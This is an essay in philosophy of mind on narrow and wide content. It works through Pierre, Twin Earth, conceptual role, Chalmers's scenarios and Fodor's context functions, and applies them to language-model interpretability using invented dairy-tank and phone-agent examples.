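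*Kripke's puzzle about belief* sets out the reasoning that turns this story into a paradox. If someone sincerely accepts a sentence that he understands, he presumably believes what it says. If a sentence is true, an accurate translation of it is also true. So "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true, and so is its translation, "Pierre believes that London is pretty." What he says in English implies that he also believes that London is not pretty. These beliefs contradict each other, but Pierre has not reasoned badly, and he could not discover the contradiction just by thinking.

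A natural response is that Pierre's beliefs conflict in their wide contents but not in their narrow ones. Roughly, he thinks that the city he heard about in France is pretty and that the city he lives in isn't, and those thoughts are consistent. David Lewis's solution also separates what Pierre believes from what the sentences mean. According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis accepted both belief reports as true but denied that Pierre believes the proposition that London is pretty or the proposition that it is not.

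Robert Stalnaker agrees that we have to distinguish the world as Pierre takes it to be from the propositions that our sentences about him normally express. But he thinks that the world according to Pierre may be just as "causally and socially infected" as the language we use to describe it. Frank Jackson has replied to Stalnaker's doubts about narrow content, but Stalnaker seems to be right about this example. If Pierre had a twin on Twin Earth, the twin would also believe in two cities, but he would believe that their rivers contain XYZ. Pierre's case shows that we need contents that distinguish Londres from London, but those contents can still be wide.

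Language models provide a rough parallel. Chalmers notes that when researchers edit a fact in a model, the change seems to depend on words rather than concepts, and that models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. If an edit made in English left the model's French answers unchanged, an interpreter who translated both sets of answers would report a contradiction. Giving the two words separate narrow contents would avoid the contradiction, as it does for Pierre. But Pierre needs new information to discover his mistake, whereas a model that can translate "fromage" already has the information it needs, so its failure to connect the two answers looks more like a failure of reasoning.

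Brian Loar argued that we can tell by introspection whether two of our thoughts have the same content, which we could not do if their content depended on chemistry we don't know about. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that conscious experience fixes the content of many of our mental states and depends only on what is inside us.

### Descriptions

If duplicates share a content, the simplest suggestion is that it is a description. For Oscar, the narrow content of "water" might be *the clear, colourless, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here*. His twin has the same description in mind, and it fits H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Without "around here", the description would fit both liquids, since each fills lakes somewhere.

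But the words in the description may themselves be wide. "Liquid" has a technical meaning that may not match how things look, and the meanings of "sky" and "lake" may also depend on the speaker's surroundings. We could replace each of these words with a further description, but some of the words in that description may be wide too. It isn't clear that we would ever reach a description made entirely of narrow terms, although Joseph Mendola has tried to develop a version of the theory that avoids the problem.

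Descriptions can also pick out the wrong thing. Suppose Luke's one substantive belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel instead. If that belief gave the content of the name "Peano" for Luke, he would be thinking about Gödel when he used it.

Both problems are worse for a model trained only on text. Replacing its words with descriptions only produces more words, as in Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A defender of the theory might say that for people the process ends with descriptions of experience, such as how water looks and tastes. A text-only model has no obvious counterpart to experience, but it does take in tokens, so its descriptions could end with the words themselves. The content of "water" would then be *whatever the writers of these texts call "water"*. The two pre-1750 models would share this content, and it would pick out the right liquid for each. It would also make "Peano"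 refer to Peano. But this approach requires the model to represent the writers of its texts, and it explains almost nothing about what the model does with a word, since every noun would have a content of the same form.

### Conceptual role

Block suggests that narrow content is *conceptual role*, which is the part that a representation plays in reasoning and decision-making, between sensory inputs and behaviour. The idea works best for logical words. Suppose that someone has a mental symbol \* that joins two sentences, and that:

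1. if she believes P and believes Q, she tends to believe P \* Q;
2. if she believes P \* Q, she tends to believe P;
3. if she believes P \* Q, she tends to believe Q.

It is reasonable to interpret \* as "and", whatever her surroundings are like. Critics reply that this reverses the order of explanation. On a standard view, "and" gets its meaning from its truth table, on which "P and Q" is true only when both parts are, and this is why the three inferences are good. The conditions also describe what she tends to infer, whereas rules of logic concern what she is entitled to infer. Block doesn't decide whether conceptual roles should include common fallacies, such as expecting tails after a run of heads. The same choice arises for language models, which learn from text written by people who commit those fallacies.

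It is much less obvious that an inferential role could give the meaning of "cat" or "Napoleon". In objecting to a related theory, Fodor argued that if "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" meant that one should look for a certain sentence in a library, it wouldn't be a question about Napoleon. Block agrees that conceptual role can't make the question about Napoleon. In his *two-factor* theory, conceptual role is only the internal part of meaning, and a second factor, perhaps a causal chain, connects the name to the man.

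Conceptual roles should be easier to study in a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, than in a brain. Take the cat direction $v$. A researcher can add a multiple of $v$ to the activations at one layer and measure the effect on any direction $u$ at a later layer:

$$E(v,u) = u \cdot (h' - h)$$

Here $h$ is the later layer's ordinary activation and $h'$ is its activation after the change. Averaging this over many texts, for every $u$, would show what V does, and similar experiments on earlier layers would show what produces it. Because the measurements extend only as far as the input and output tokens, duplicates would give the same results in any environment.

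These measurements would cover V's whole causal role, of which its conceptual role is only a part. Block compares this to herring, which have many kinds of effects, only some of them part of their culinary role. V might make "purrs" more likely than "purr", because "cat" is singular, and might also make "animal" more likely. Only the second effect looks like part of an inference about cats. But we can't identify the inferences from the measurements alone, and we can't use V's meaning to identify them, since conceptual role is supposed to explain that meaning.

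One might hope to avoid this by using probabilities. Hartry Field proposed that two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role if and only if

$$P(A \mid C) = P(B \mid C)$$

for every other sentence C. A language model seems to supply these numbers directly. But Field's probabilities are degrees of belief, and a language model's are probabilities that a text will continue in a certain way. "The Earth is flat" is a likely continuation of "Some people still insist that", and this tells us nothing about whether the model considers the statement true.

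### Holism and fine-tuning

Suppose one person infers from "it's a tiger" to "it's dangerous" and another doesn't. If every inference counts towards conceptual role, they mean different things by "tiger". "Dangerous" also has a different role for each of them, and so does every word they connect with danger. This is *holism*, on which a change in one role threatens to change all the others. We could count only the inferences that belong to a word's definition, but Block points out that "cat" and "dog" would then have the same role, because both imply "animal" and the inference from "cat" to "probably purrs" isn't part of a definition.

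Fine-tuning makes the problem acute. If a developer trains a model on the single false claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model connects the tower with a different city, so the roles of its states for the tower, Paris and Rome all change. Those states help define the roles of others, such as those for France and Italy, so the change spreads through the network. Fine-tuning can also change many weights, including some that the model uses for unrelated subjects, so $E(v,u)$ may change slightly even when $v$ does not concern the tower.

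If states share content only when they have exactly the same role, the training may change the content of every state in the model. We then couldn't say that the model used to represent the tower as being in Paris and now represents the *same* tower as being in Rome, because it would now be representing something else. This is a serious problem for interpretability, since a developer who corrects a false belief wants to know whether the correction worked.

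Block's solution is to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, much as credences replace the choice between believing and not believing. This is promising for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because both versions have the same architecture. A researcher could compare the effects of corresponding states and might find that the state for cats had hardly changed. But to score similarity, someone has to decide how much each inference counts, such as whether "cats are animals" matters more than "cats are popular on the internet". Comparing two models that started from different random weights would be harder still, because the researcher would first have to work out which of their states correspond.

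Fodor raised a more basic objection, accusing Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that what remains of meaning after we take away its relation to the world is still semantic. Subtracting colour from redness doesn't leave colourless redness. Block himself asks "is narrow content really content?" but regards the issue as verbal. He is happy to call conceptual role a *determinant* of content, as long as it contributes something important to a theory of meaning. That may be enough for a theory of meaning, but Chalmers's thought log needs more, because each entry has to report what the system takes to be the case, and a table of causal effects doesn't specify what would make a judgment true.

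### Scenarios

David Chalmers has proposed a kind of narrow content that does have truth conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he starts from what a thinker can't rule out *a priori*, that is, without any appeal to experience. A *scenario* is a way the world could be, for all one can tell a priori, with every detail filled in. A thought *endorses* a scenario when someone who accepted that the scenario is actual should accept the thought as true. The narrow content of a thought $T$ is then

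$$N(T) = \{\, s : T \text{ endorses } s \,\}$$

Oscar thinks that there is water in the lakes. In one scenario, the clear liquid in the lakes is XYZ. If Oscar learned that the world was really like this, he would conclude that water was XYZ, not that there was no water in the lakes. So his thought endorses the scenario, and so does his twin's. But given that water is in fact H₂O, if XYZ had filled the lakes instead, there would have been no water in them. Considering a scenario as actual gives the narrow content, while considering it as an alternative to how things are gives the wide content. Unlike a context function, which returns different wide contents for different environments, $N(T)$ gives truth conditions directly.

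The method works only if the scenario is described neutrally. If the description used the word "water" for what is in the lakes, it would presuppose the answer, and Oscar and his twin would understand it differently. The description therefore has to avoid words whose reference can differ between twins. In his excursus, Chalmers argues that Putnam's examples apply to names and natural-kind words but not, at least in their core uses, to words such as "two", "and", "cause", "part", "friend" and "conscious". If these and similar words are enough to describe a whole scenario, the method avoids the regress that the theory of descriptions faced.

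Chalmers excludes cases in which speakers rely on others to fix what their words refer to, because almost any word could then refer to different things when twins use it. People who understand the number zero needn't defer to anyone about it. A language model may always defer, since it learned all its words from text that people wrote. For those who think that *every* use of a word is deferential, Chalmers suggests comparing speakers whose whole communities are twins. On this approach, a model's contents would depend on the internal features of the people who wrote its training text as well as on its own. Such contents would be narrower than ordinary ones, but two duplicate models might not share them if the people who wrote their training text differed internally.

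Researchers could ask a model about scenarios, but its answers may depend on the wording. Consider two prompts:

- "Chemists have discovered that the liquid in our lakes is XYZ. Is it water?"
- "Imagine a planet whose lakes contain XYZ instead of H₂O. Is it water?"

A model that answers yes to the first and no to the second may be consistent, because the first prompt presents XYZ as actual and the second presents it as an alternative. Different answers are more worrying when both wordings present the scenario as actual, for instance if the answer changes when "liquid" becomes "fluid" or when the question comes before the description.

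Such changes don't by themselves show that there is no narrow content. Endorsement depends on what one *should* accept, so some answers can be mistakes. People also misread complicated questions, and we usually give more weight to what they say after thinking it over. For a model, we might use its answer after a long chain of reasoning, or its most common answer across many wordings. But these methods may disagree, and the definition of endorsement doesn't settle which of them reveals what the model should accept. If no further fact settles this, the model's thought doesn't determinately endorse or exclude the scenario. We might still say that the thought endorses the scenarios that every reasonable method counts as endorsed, and leaves undecided those on which the methods disagree.

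A prompt also describes only a small part of a scenario, whereas a scenario is supposed to specify every detail. The answer comes from the whole model, so it doesn't directly reveal the content of a particular state such as V. Researchers would also have to show that V led the model to its answer.

### Narrow contents in a thought log

Chalmers doesn't think that interpretability always needs a precise theory of narrow content. In his 2025 draft, he suggests that narrow content may be enough for many interpretability purposes. As a compromise, he proposes using facts about the environment where they are available and relatively narrow contents where they aren't. An interpreter who doesn't know what fills the lakes can write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", usually without losing much of the explanation.

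This seems right when the aim is to explain why a system acted as it did. But suppose a phone company runs two AI agents, one to answer calls and one to send bills. The first talks to a woman and judges that *the caller has cancelled her contract*. The second judges that *the holder of account 881 still has a contract*, and sends her a bill. The caller is the holder of account 881, but neither agent has that information. She complains, and a developer looks at the logs.

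Entries in these narrow terms explain what each agent did. They also help to identify the mistake, because the developer can check whether the holder of account 881 still has a contract. But the developer can't tell from the logs that the agents disagree, since the two judgments are consistent as written. For that, the developer needs to know that both are about the same woman, which is a fact about their wide contents. Narrow contents distinguish two ways of thinking about one thing, which made them useful in Pierre's case but is a disadvantage here.

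Egan favours wide contents for explaining how a system gets information about its normal environment. The phone company needs this kind of explanation because it wants to know how well its agents keep track of actual customers.

Chalmers's compromise can handle the case if the company has kept the right records. A phone number that links the call to account 881 would let the developer replace both descriptions with the woman's name. If she withheld her number and the first agent never asked who she was, the developer could still use the log to explain why that agent recorded a cancellation, but wouldn't know whose contract to cancel.

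## Functions from environments to contents

The developer at the phone company couldn't tell whose contract the first agent's judgment was about, but could work out how that depended on who made the call. If the holder of account 881 made it, the judgment was about her contract, and if another customer did, it was about that customer's. Stephen White in 1982 and Jerry Fodor in 1987 proposed that a state's narrow content is a dependence of this kind, a function that takes an environment and returns the wide content the state would have there.

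### The mapping proposal

In an invented example, a dairy uses a language model to monitor a storage tank. The model reads a log from sensors that record the liquid's level, temperature and clarity, and goes into an internal state $s$, which it would express as "the tank holds water". H₂O, XYZ and a certain clear acid would all produce the same log. The people who wrote the model's training text lived among either H₂O or XYZ, but the text is identical token for token either way, and so are the finished weights, as with the two pre-1750 models. Since the prompt and the log don't vary either, the model is in state $s$ in every case.

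The example assumes that Putnam is right about "water" and that the model's internal state $s$ is about the same liquid as the model's word. Someone who rejects these assumptions may think $s$ has the same content in every environment.

Let $E$ be the set of environments and $\mathcal{P}(W)$ the set of all propositions, where $W$ is again the set of possible worlds. The proposal is that the narrow content of $s$ is a function

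$$f_s : E \to \mathcal{P}(W)$$

where $f_s(e)$ is the wide content of $s$ in environment $e$. If the writers lived among XYZ, $f_s(e)$ is the set of worlds in which the tank holds XYZ. If they lived among H₂O, it is the set of worlds in which the tank holds H₂O. We can call $f_s$ the *context function* of $s$.

Fodor argues that duplicates share this function, as Stich (2011) explains in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*. He supposes that some relation between his twin and Twin Earth makes the twin's "water" thoughts about XYZ. Because Fodor and his twin have identical brains, Fodor's own "water" thoughts would have been about XYZ if he had stood in that relation to Twin Earth. The twins are in different environments, but the contents of their thoughts depend on the environment in the same way. So the function is narrow almost by definition, because everything that could make duplicates differ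 is part of its input.

Fodor first described narrow content as what remains of a wide content once we take away the conditions that "anchor" it to an environment. This sounds like the fallacy of subtraction he accused Block of, but Stich notes that Fodor warned against taking the description literally and preferred to speak of a function from environments to contents. Such a function doesn't require any leftover piece of meaning inside the system.

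Two states have the same context function if they would have the same wide content in every environment. This may make context functions more stable than conceptual roles. Suppose the dairy fine-tunes its model on thousands of reports about leaks. The model now connects "water" with leaks, so the role of its state for water has changed. But in each environment the state presumably still refers to the liquid that the writers called "water", in which case its context function has not changed.

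It is unclear how much of a system should stay the same when we imagine its state in another environment. *Some proposals for understanding narrow content* (2004), a set of course notes, asks whether the believer's other internal states may change. In the tank example, the weights and the text are the same throughout, so nothing internal changes. A looser standard would cover more cases, but Stalnaker and Block object that it is hard to find one that works.

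### Character and content

Fodor modelled his proposal on David Kaplan's theory of words such as "I", "here" and "yesterday". Kaplan (1989), in *Demonstratives*, points out that if one person says "I was insulted yesterday" and someone else repeats the words a day later, they say different things. Kaplan calls what each of them says the *content* of the sentence. The sentence also has a meaning that doesn't change, which includes the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. He calls this its *character*. He represents both as functions:

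$$\text{character}: \text{contexts} \to \text{contents}$$

$$\text{content}: \text{circumstances} \to \text{truth values}$$

A context is the situation in which someone uses the sentence, and a circumstance is a possible situation in which we ask whether what they said is true.

Kaplan once tried to use a single list of factors, such as a world, a person, a place and a time, and he explains why this fails. "I am here now" is true relative to a list only if the person is at the place at that time, so it is false relative to most lists. Yet nobody can say it falsely. If we allow only the lists that put the person in the right place, the sentence is true relative to all of them. But then "Necessarily, I am here now" is also true, since a sentence is necessary if it is true relative to every list. That is wrong, because Kaplan could have been at home in his garden instead of giving his talk.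 The solution is to use two lists, one for the context, which must put the speaker in the right place, and one for the circumstance, which need not.

In the tank example, an environment likewise both helps to fix what $s$ represents, as a context does, and contains the liquid that makes $s$ true or false, as a circumstance does.

The comparison with Kaplan has limits. Linguistic convention gives a word its character, which competent speakers know. No convention governs the model's internal states, and the model needn't represent how their contents depend on where its training text came from. Fodor borrows the structure of Kaplan's theory to describe how a thought's content varies between planets, but he isn't applying Kaplan's account of "water", since Kaplan holds that words other than indexicals have the same content in every context.

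### Acquisition and occurrence

If someone transported Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H₂O the next morning, and he would mistake the XYZ in his glass for water. An environment must therefore include the place where a thinker acquired a concept as well as the place where he is now using it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White's version of the proposal treats these separately. His function takes an environment of acquisition and returns a second function, which takes an environment of occurrence and returns a wide content:

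$$g_s : A \to \big(O \to \mathcal{P}(W)\big)$$

Here $A$ is the set of environments of acquisition and $O$ the set of environments of occurrence.

For a language model, the natural counterparts are training and deployment. Suppose a laundry uses the same model and prompt as the dairy, and one morning the two logs are identical. Both instances are then in state $s$. What "water" refers to depends on where the writers of the training text lived, and what "the tank" refers to depends on which tank the log comes from.

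| | Deployed at the dairy | Deployed at the laundry |
|---|---|---|
| Trained among H₂O | The dairy's tank holds H₂O | The laundry's tank holds H₂O |
| Trained among XYZ | The dairy's tank holds XYZ | The laundry's tank holds XYZ |

"Trained among H₂O" is short for "trained on text by people who lived among H₂O". Each row gives a function from places of deployment to contents, which $g_s$ returns for that row's training environment. Fodor's function $f_s$ takes a single environment that includes both the training and the deployment, so $f_s(e) = g_s(e)(e)$.

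Training corresponds closely, but not exactly, to acquisition. If Oscar stayed on Twin Earth for years, many philosophers think his "water" thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ without his noticing, a change known as *slow switching*. A model whose weights don't change after training has less opportunity for this, because it carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. The reference of its words might still change if that reference depends on what its current users mean.

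A model can also pick up a name during deployment. Suppose an engineer at the dairy pastes in a note calling the tank's new lining "Corvane", a name that appears nowhere in the model's training text. The model can then use the name for the rest of the conversation. Because the model acquired the name from the note, what it refers to depends on the engineer's surroundings. The environment of acquisition may therefore differ from one concept to another within the same model.

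### The tank in four environments

To see what a context function looks like in full, keep the model at the dairy and vary only two things, the liquid that the writers lived among and the liquid in the tank. The encyclopedia works through a similar case with three environments and a beaker. The tank example has four:

- $c_1$: trained among XYZ, and the tank holds XYZ;
- $c_2$: trained among H₂O, and the tank holds H₂O;
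- $c_3$: trained among H₂O, and the tank holds acid;
- $c_4$: trained among H₂O, and the tank holds XYZ.

Each environment $c_i$ belongs to the possible world $w_i$. Each row of the table gives the wide content that $s$ has in one environment, by showing whether that content is true (T) or false (F) in each of the four worlds.

| Environment | $w_1$ (XYZ in tank) | $w_2$ (H₂O in tank) | $w_3$ (acid in tank) | $w_4$ (XYZ in tank) |
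|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ (trained among XYZ) | **T** | F | F | T |
| $c_2$ (trained among H₂O) | F | **T** | F | F |
| $c_3$ (trained among H₂O) | F | T | **F** | F |
| $c_4$ (trained among H₂O) | F | T | F | **F** |

In $c_1$, the content of $s$ is that the tank holds XYZ. This is true in $w_1$ and $w_4$, where the tank holds XYZ. It is false in $w_2$, where the tank holds H₂O, and in $w_3$, where it holds acid.

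In $c_2$, $c_3$ and $c_4$, the content of $s$ is that the tank holds H₂O. This is true in $w_2$ and false in the other three worlds, where the tank holds XYZ or acid. These rows are identical because the writers lived among H₂O in all three environments. Changing the liquid in the tank affects whether $s$ is true, but not its content.

The cells away from the diagonal are easy to misread. The first row is false at $w_2$ because it takes its content from $c_1$, and the tank in $w_2$ does not hold XYZ. The model's duplicate in $w_2$ has a state about H₂O, but that state's content does not affect the first row.

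Kaplan gives a similar warning about pointing. Suppose someone points at Paul and truly says, "He lives in Princeton." If Paul and another man, Charles, had disguised themselves as each other and swapped places, the same gesture and words would have produced a statement about Charles. The original statement would still have been about Paul, and true as long as Paul lived in Princeton.

The bold cells show whether $s$ is true in the environment that gives it its content. It is true in $c_1$ but false in $c_4$, even though the tank holds XYZ and the model is in the same internal state in both. In $c_1$, the writers lived among XYZ and called it "water", so the model is right about the tank. In $c_4$, they called H₂O "water" but XYZ has got into the tank, so the model makes the same mistake as Oscar does about the XYZ in his glass.

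### Putting a context function into words

Oscar and his twin share a context function, but it is hard to say what they both think. They don't both think that water is wet, because the twin's thought is about XYZ, or that XYZ is wet, because Oscar's thought is about water. Fodor answered that we can't express the shared content in English, but can "sneak up on" it by mentioning the sentence "Water is wet", which both of them would use.

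Stich thinks Fodor could say more. He introduces square brackets, so that "believes that [water is wet]" applies to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their duplicates. In one example, pots are aluminium in the south of a country and molybdenum in the north, where people call molybdenum "aluminium". A southerner believes that pots are typically aluminium, and his northern duplicate believes that pots are typically molybdenum. Each of them has both bracketed beliefs, that [pots are typically aluminium] and that [pots are typically molybdenum], which can look odd. As Stich says, this isn't surprising, since the brackets were meant to ignore the difference between duplicates.

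Brackets are less precise than context functions. They give the same narrow content to any two states that share a wide content, so they would not distinguish Pierre's thoughts about Londres from his thoughts about London. Suppose another model has read a chemist's report on the tank and is in a state $t$, which it would express as "the tank holds H₂O". In $c_2$, $s$ and $t$ have the same wide content. But if "H₂O" refers to the same compound in every environment, then $t$ is still about H₂O in $c_1$, where $s$ is about XYZ. The two states therefore have different context functions, although the bracketed content [the tank holds H₂O] applies to both.

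### The diagonal proposition

A context function doesn't have truth conditions of its own. If we know only that the model is in state $s$, we can't say whether that state is true in $w_4$, because the first row of the table gives T and the other rows give F. We have to choose an environment first, and that gives us an ordinary wide content. Fodor recognised this problem. A content is supposed to determine when a state is true, so the lack of truth conditions is a reason to doubt that a context function is a content.

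The bold cells suggest a solution. They run T, T, F, F, and together they give the *diagonal proposition* of $s$, the condition that holds at an environment just when the content that $s$ would have there is true there:

$$D_s = \{\, e \in E : w(e) \in f_s(e) \,\}$$

Here $w(e)$ is the world that $e$ belongs to. For the four environments in the table, $D_s$ contains $c_1$ and $c_2$ but not $c_3$ or $c_4$. We no longer have to choose a row before asking whether the state is true, because each environment determines its own row.

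For this to work in general, an environment has to specify which system we mean. If Earth and Twin Earth were in the same universe, each with its own copy of the model, the world alone wouldn't determine whose "water" we meant. Philosophers therefore use *centred worlds*, possible worlds with an individual and a time marked in them. In the tank example, the individual is one instance of the model, and the time is when it finishes reading the log.

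$D_s$ is roughly the condition that *the tank holds the liquid that the writers of the training text called "water"*. This differs from each of the wide contents in the table. It also differs from the condition that the tank holds either H₂O or XYZ, which is true in $w_4$ as well as in $w_1$ and $w_2$. Without $c_4$, we couldn't have distinguished these two conditions, since both would have been T, T, F.

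The diagonal proposition specifies when the state is true. It involves the writers because they help to fix what the state is about. It doesn't require the model to represent them, unlike the similar description that a defender of descriptive content might offer.

Robert Stalnaker invented diagonal propositions for a different purpose, to explain conversations. In *Assertion Revisited*, a police officer stops a driver who isn't wearing the glasses his licence requires. The driver says "I've got contacts", and the officer replies that it doesn't matter who the driver knows. The driver's words mean one thing in the actual world and another in the world as the officer takes it to be. Stalnaker records both meanings in a table like the one for the tank.

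In his main example, a person called O'Leary doesn't know that Hesperus, which appears in the evening, is the same planet as Phosphorus, which appears in the morning. His friend Daniels tells him, "Hesperus is Phosphorus". If a name refers to the same thing in every possible world, this sentence is true in all of them, so O'Leary shouldn't learn anything from it. But let $i$ be the actual world and $j$ a world in which people gave the two names to two different bodies.

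| | $i$ (one planet) | $j$ (two bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| What the sentence means in $i$ | **T** | T |
| What the sentence means in $j$ | F | **F** |

Each row has the same truth value in both worlds, whereas the diagonal is true in $i$ and false in $j$. Stalnaker concludes that the diagonal is the information Daniels conveys.

Stalnaker also explains how his tables differ from Kaplan's characters. The character of "I am flying to Canberra tomorrow", along with who said it and when, explains why the sentence expresses a particular proposition. In Stalnaker's tables, the entries are instead explained by what the sentence means in each world, which we have to work out before we can fill in the table.

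The table for $s$ seems more like Stalnaker's. We filled in its rows by asking what Putnam's view implies about each environment, without consulting any rule inside the model. An advocate of narrow content wants the internal state to explain why $s$ has its wide contents, as a character would, but so far the table only records how those contents depend on the environment, which is where Stalnaker's objections to Fodor begin.

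The encyclopedia says it isn't clear whether anyone has proposed diagonal propositions as a theory of narrow content, though some philosophers have read Chalmers's early work this way. In *The Components of Content* (1995 version), Chalmers acknowledges that his framework is clearly related to those of Kaplan and Stalnaker. His scenarios give the same answers as the diagonal for the four environments here. If the model accepted that its word came from people who lived among H₂O and that the tank held XYZ, it should conclude that the tank didn't hold water. The two approaches differ over a world where the tank holds water but no model is monitoring it. Chalmers's method can still evaluate the thought that the tank holds water, but the diagonal is undefined because there is no instance of $s$ there to have a content.

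### Context functions and belief profiles

A context function is easy to confuse with a *belief profile*, which maps each deployment setting to what a model believes in that setting, or how strongly it believes it. A deployment setting includes the system prompt, tools, documents, conversation so far and users. Both functions describe how something varies with the model's circumstances, but they hold different things fixed.

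| | Context function | Belief profile |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to | One internal state, such as $s$ | A model |
| What stays fixed | The weights and the text, and so the internal state | The weights |
| What varies | The environment in training and deployment | The deployment setting |
| What it returns | The wide content of that state | What the model believes, or how strongly |

Suppose a manager changes the dairy's system prompt from "This tank stores drinking water" to "This tank stores cleaning acid". Given the same log as before, the model now answers that the tank holds acid. The manager might conclude that the contents of the model's states depend on its surroundings, as externalists believe.

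That would be a mistake, because a new system prompt changes the activations and so puts the model in a different state from $s$, with its own context function. Content is wide only if exact duplicates could differ in it, and these two runs aren't duplicates.

If all content is narrow, the content of a model's state is some function $N(\theta, x)$ of its weights $\theta$ and the text $x$ it has processed. The two runs at the dairy have the same weights but different texts, so their contents could still differ. The model's answers would change in the same way whether internalists or externalists were right, so the change is not evidence for either view. Internalists such as Segal and Crane can accept that what people believe depends on what they have read.

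A real comparison would keep the prompt and the log the same and change something that never reaches the model as text, which is how $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ. If the externalist is right, the content of $s$ changes between them but the model's answers don't. So a model that gives the same answer under every prompt could still have wide contents.

Some changes in deployment setting do leave the internal state alone. When the laundry and the dairy use the same prompt and their logs match, the two instances are duplicates, but one is about the laundry's tank and the other about the dairy's. A change of setting can therefore affect content in two ways, which we can write as

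$$b(d) = f_{s(d)}\big(e(d)\big)$$

where $s(d)$ is the internal state that the model is in when it answers a given question in setting $d$, and $e(d)$ is the environment, including the training environment. Changing the prompt changes $s(d)$. Moving the model to the laundry with the same prompt and an identical log changes only $e(d)$, and moving it there with a new prompt changes both.

The formula gives only the content of the state. A full belief profile must also include whether the model believes that content and how strongly. To get a single answer to what the model believes, we then need a rule for summarising the profile.

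Suppose an auditor tries a thousand prompts on the dairy's model and finds a thousand different internal states. Even if she could identify the wide content of every state, she would learn the value of each context function in only one environment, because the model has only one training history. To fill in the rest of the table for $s$, she would have to work out what the same state would have been about if the writers had lived somewhere else, which she could not learn from more prompts.

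## Stalnaker's and Block's objections, and the replies

Even if an auditor could complete the table for $s$, and so learn what the dairy's model represents in each environment, she could still ask whether the table gives the content of $s$ or only lists the contents $s$ would have in different environments. Fodor came close to the second answer. He had conceded that a context function can't be put into English and has no truth conditions of its own. Stich quotes him insisting in one passage that narrow contents "aren't semantically evaluable" and allowing in another that they are evaluable "relative to a context". Fodor also called his view, in a certain sense, a "no content" account of narrow content.

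This dispute is about more than the word "content". Suppose a thought log recorded only the context function of $s$. A developer who read the entry would know which facts to look up to learn what the model takes to be the case, but she couldn't learn it from the entry alone. So a context function isn't content in the sense that determines when a state is true.

### Brackets

Valerie Walker, like Stich, used square brackets to avoid Fodor's first concession, so that "believes that [water is wet]" applies to everyone who believes that water is wet and to their duplicates. Curtis Brown objected that the brackets can't distinguish between people who share a wide content but think differently. Oscar and an expert chemist both believe that water is wet, but only the chemist knows what water is made of, so they draw different conclusions from that belief.

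The brackets also fail to give each belief a single narrow content. In Stich's example of the two metals, a northerner who knows little about metals has both bracketed beliefs, that [pots are typically molybdenum] and that [pots are typically aluminium]. A northern expert who can tell the metals apart has only the first, because his southern duplicate would notice that the local pots looked and felt wrong and so wouldn't believe that they were aluminium. Nothing determines which of the two bracketed contents is *the* narrow content of the first northerner's belief.

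Stich accepts that bracketed content is coarse and uses this against Fodor. If someone Helen Keller trusted told her there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it. So would Stich, and their beliefs would have the same bracketed content. But Stich would also form this belief if he saw or heard the cat, which Keller, who was deaf and blind, could not do. Stich calls such causal connections *fat syntax*. If the mind is a kind of computer, its laws depend on these connections, and many of those laws will apply to only one of the two beliefs. The same would be true of two language models if only one could take in images.

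Kenneth Taylor replied that context functions can make finer distinctions than brackets. In some environments Keller's thought and Stich's might have different wide contents, and then their functions would differ. Stich isn't sure what it would mean for him to be in Keller's context, and asks whether he would have to be deaf and blind, or to have lived her life. And if the functions separate him from Keller, they may also separate him from everyone who differs from him in any way, so that "only doppelgangers will have thoughts with the same narrow content".

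### Footprints, stones and bags

In "On What's in the Head" (1989), Stalnaker agrees that belief, as we ordinarily understand it, is a relation between a thinker and the world, but he raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can separate out the thinker's contribution to that relation. *What's in the head* (2025), a course handout on the essay, explains his comparison with footprints. A hollow in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. We can define a "narrow footprint" as any foot-shaped hollow, whatever made it, but "foot-shaped" still depends on the normal shape of feet, which isn't a fact about the sand. The definition also works only because feet are alike. If "footprint" covered the tracks of every animal, the narrow version would be a list of unrelated shapes and of little use to a theory.

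States that represent cats may be in that position. In one network, researchers might find a single direction that responds to cats, but networks that started from different random weights may use quite different directions. These directions may have nothing in common except their relation to cats or to text about cats.

A footprint at least has a shape, but other relational properties correspond to nothing internal. One example is a stone's distance from the nearest post office. A function takes a location and returns this distance, and all duplicates of the stone share it. But a feather in the same places would have the same function, so we learn nothing about the stone from it. Any relational property yields some function from surroundings to values, so the fact that $s$ has such a function doesn't show that anything inside the model represents.

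Weight is a more encouraging comparison, and the handout mentions it in connection with narrow belief. An object of mass $m$ in a gravitational field of strength $g$ has the weight

$$W(g) = mg$$

so a 10-kilogram bag weighs about 98 newtons on Earth and 16 on the Moon. A heavier bag has a different function from places to weights, and one internal property, its mass, explains the difference. The model's states are more like bags than stones in this respect. Its state $s$, "the tank holds water", and the state $t$, "the tank holds H₂O", would have different wide contents if the writers of the training text had lived among XYZ, so what is inside the model does make a difference.

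But nobody has found a property of $s$ that determines its content in each environment, as a bag's mass determines its weight in each place. We filled in the table by applying Putnam's view of "water". Someone who thinks that training gives a model's states the job of tracking text would fill it in differently, even for the same weights. Stalnaker similarly objects that Fodor says what narrow content should be but not how to specify the function, or how the head alone determines it. Twin Earth makes the task look easier than it is, because we stipulate that the twins share every internal property without saying what those properties are. Researchers can list all of a network's internal properties, but Stalnaker's objection still applies, since a list of weights contains no rule for filling in the table.

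### Sentences in the head

Stalnaker also thinks Fodor's proposal rests on a speculative assumption about the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor held that mental representations have an internal structure much like a sentence's. If Oscar has an inner word for water, that word's role in his thinking might determine how its reference depends on his surroundings.

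On Stalnaker's own theory, as Stanley explains it in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, a belief that $p$ is a state that someone would be in, under optimal conditions, only if $p$ were true, and because $p$ was true. The state must also dispose them to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if $p$ and their other beliefs were true. The theory doesn't require inner words, so two agents could share a belief even if they represented it in radically different forms.

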